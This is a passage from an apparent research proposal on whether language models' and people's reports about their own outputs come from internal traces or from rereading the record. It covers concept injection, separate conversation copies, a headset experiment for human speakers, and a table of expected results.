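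A model could produce even a large D by predicting what it would have said. To check, the researchers could copy the conversation, ask the model in one copy which food it would name now, and let it continue writing in another. If the injection changes which answers the model disowns but not which food it would name, the verdict probably doesn't come from a fresh prediction. If the continued text also drifts back towards the injected food, the trace affects the writing as well as the report. The copies must stay separate because otherwise the model's answer to one question would be part of the conversation when it answers the next.

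A human version could use the headset. The experimenter would tell speakers either that the voice they hear is their own or that it is somebody else's, and would show them the colour either well before they speak or at the last moment, to vary how long they have to settle on a word. This controls the intention much less precisely than an injection controls a network's activity, and the extra time would also improve their memory of the colour. The experimenter should therefore interrupt some speakers partway through a long sentence and ask what they are saying. Researchers should also stop the model partway through its answer, so that they question both during the act.

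| Position | Expected result for people | Expected result for models |
|---|---|---|
| Both read a record | Reports follow the record and its label | The same |
| Both combine a record with a trace | The trace shifts reports, most of all when the record is unclear | The same, perhaps more weakly |
| Failures come after the act | Partway through, reports follow the intention despite a false record | Reports follow the transcript even partway through |

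People might match the last row while they are speaking and the middle row a minute later. If models did the same, the contrast between people and models would weaken, even though the claim about people would still hold.
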